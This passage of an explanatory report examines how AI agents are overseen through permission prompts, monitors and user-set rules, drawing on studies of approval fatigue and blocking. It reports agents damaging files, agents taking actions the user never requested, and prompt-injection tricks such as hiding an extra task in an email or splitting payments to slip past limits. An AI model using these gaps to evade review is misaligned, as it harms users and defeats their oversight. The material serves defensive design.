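Label checks let the monitor allow some calls that would otherwise have needed approval, without changing what the agent could do. Planning made a much bigger difference, but its effect depended on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 compared with 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without any approvals.

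On WASP, a set of web-browsing tests, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The tasks only required the agent to comment on or upvote a post, so it never had to open the untrusted text.

The extra planning uses more computing, which raised the average cost of a banking task with GPT-4o from 0.4 cents with label checks alone to 3.9 cents with Prudentia. That is still cheap compared with a person's time. A more serious drawback is that endorsing an email makes all of it trusted. If an attacker has hidden an eleventh task in the email with ten tasks, one careless click makes that task trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the reviewer would notice an attack, and leave the design of such prompts to future work.

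### How carefully people read approval prompts

The available evidence suggests that people often miss attacks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do object when they read closely.

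A controlled test gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Even so, the decline within sessions is evidence against the idea that more prompts mean more safety.

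Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the permission prompt didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show the code in that file.

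Stateful rules make this harder, because the reason to refuse a call may be several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, and the prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

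The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge such requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and the full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
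| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined into one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing reviewers the history helped, but it doubled the time each decision took, and they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Real users would probably do worse, since they see far fewer attacks and have less reason to be suspicious.

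Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block calls automatically. With one small model as the agent, blocking reduced the number of attacked runs with a harmful effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of completed ordinary runs fell from 104 to 100. For violations that the monitor can recognize, refusing the call works better than asking and only slightly reduces how many ordinary runs are completed.

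### When users write their own rules

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set permissions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked about every action, and a second only about those a model had flagged. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

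| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model flags some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The rules reduced the number of prompts, but once Yan included the time to set them up, the saving was too small to distinguish from chance. The rules also gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that reviewed every action individually. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, so the size of this gap is uncertain. But people, rather than rules, approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

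A category such as "spending money" is also too broad to separate a ride to the airport, which the user had asked for, from a lounge pass, which the user hadn't. The refund rule can make that kind of distinction, but few users could write it.

### Choosing how tight a rule should be

A simple calculation shows when a prompt is worth its cost. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed call is harmful, *L* the loss if it runs, *d* the chance that a person catches it, and *c* the cost of the person's attention. Asking is worthwhile when

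*d* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Reversibility mainly affects *L*, because a user who can undo an action loses little more than the time it takes to undo it. Exposure to untrusted content mainly affects *q*, because an agent that hasn't read any can still make mistakes but can't have been hijacked by it.

Suppose a careful review of a $1,000 payment takes 33 seconds, worth 18 cents at $20 an hour, and catches 76 percent of harmful requests, as with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. If 1 payment in 10,000 is harmful before the agent has read any untrusted content, asking the user to approve each one saves about 8 cents on average, less than the review costs. If 1 in 100 is harmful afterwards, asking saves $7.60. Those two rates are invented, and an operator will rarely know the real ones. A loss that the user could never recover from should have a rule even if it is very unlikely.

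The calculation also leaves out that every unnecessary prompt makes people less attentive, which lowers *d* for the prompts that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated payment approvals under assumed levels of fatigue and found that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions. When prompts covered only amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 percent of sessions, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without a prompt.

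*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which a monitor first refuses actions that are always too dangerous, then allows those with little risk, and asks a person about the rest. Claude Code's auto mode similarly lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits later.

For the four-tool assistant, an operator might choose these rules.

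| Call | Can the user undo it? | Before reading untrusted content | After reading untrusted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox or list_transactions | nothing to undo | allow | allow |
| send_email to someone the user named in the request | no | allow | allow, unless the text contains private data from elsewhere |
| any other send_email | no | allow | ask |
| send_money that matches an incoming payment not yet refunded, up to $100 a day in total | rarely | allow | allow |
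| any other send_money | rarely | ask | ask, showing where the account details came from |

The two reading tools never need approval, but the monitor records their use because that use determines which column applies. Checking an email for private data requires labels or text matching, and an operator who has neither should require approval instead.

Dana's $40 refund goes through without a prompt, even if the bank's listing contains messages from strangers. An agent that refunds the wrong person loses at most $100 a day. A legitimate refund of $150 now leads to a question instead of a refusal. The limit has to apply to the daily total, because in the simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded without a daily limit and never with one.

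Emails are likely to produce the most approval prompts. A user who relies on the assistant to answer thirty messages a day would soon approve each reply out of habit. The operator could reduce the number of prompts by having an isolated model read the messages and return only fixed choices, or by using a task policy that permits replies only to the people who wrote.

Operators can sometimes change the tool instead of tightening the rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. Making the action recoverable is better still. For example, an operator could make an email deletion tool move messages to a folder that keeps them for thirty days. The assistant could then clear out junk without asking, and the user could find a wrongly deleted email in a minute.
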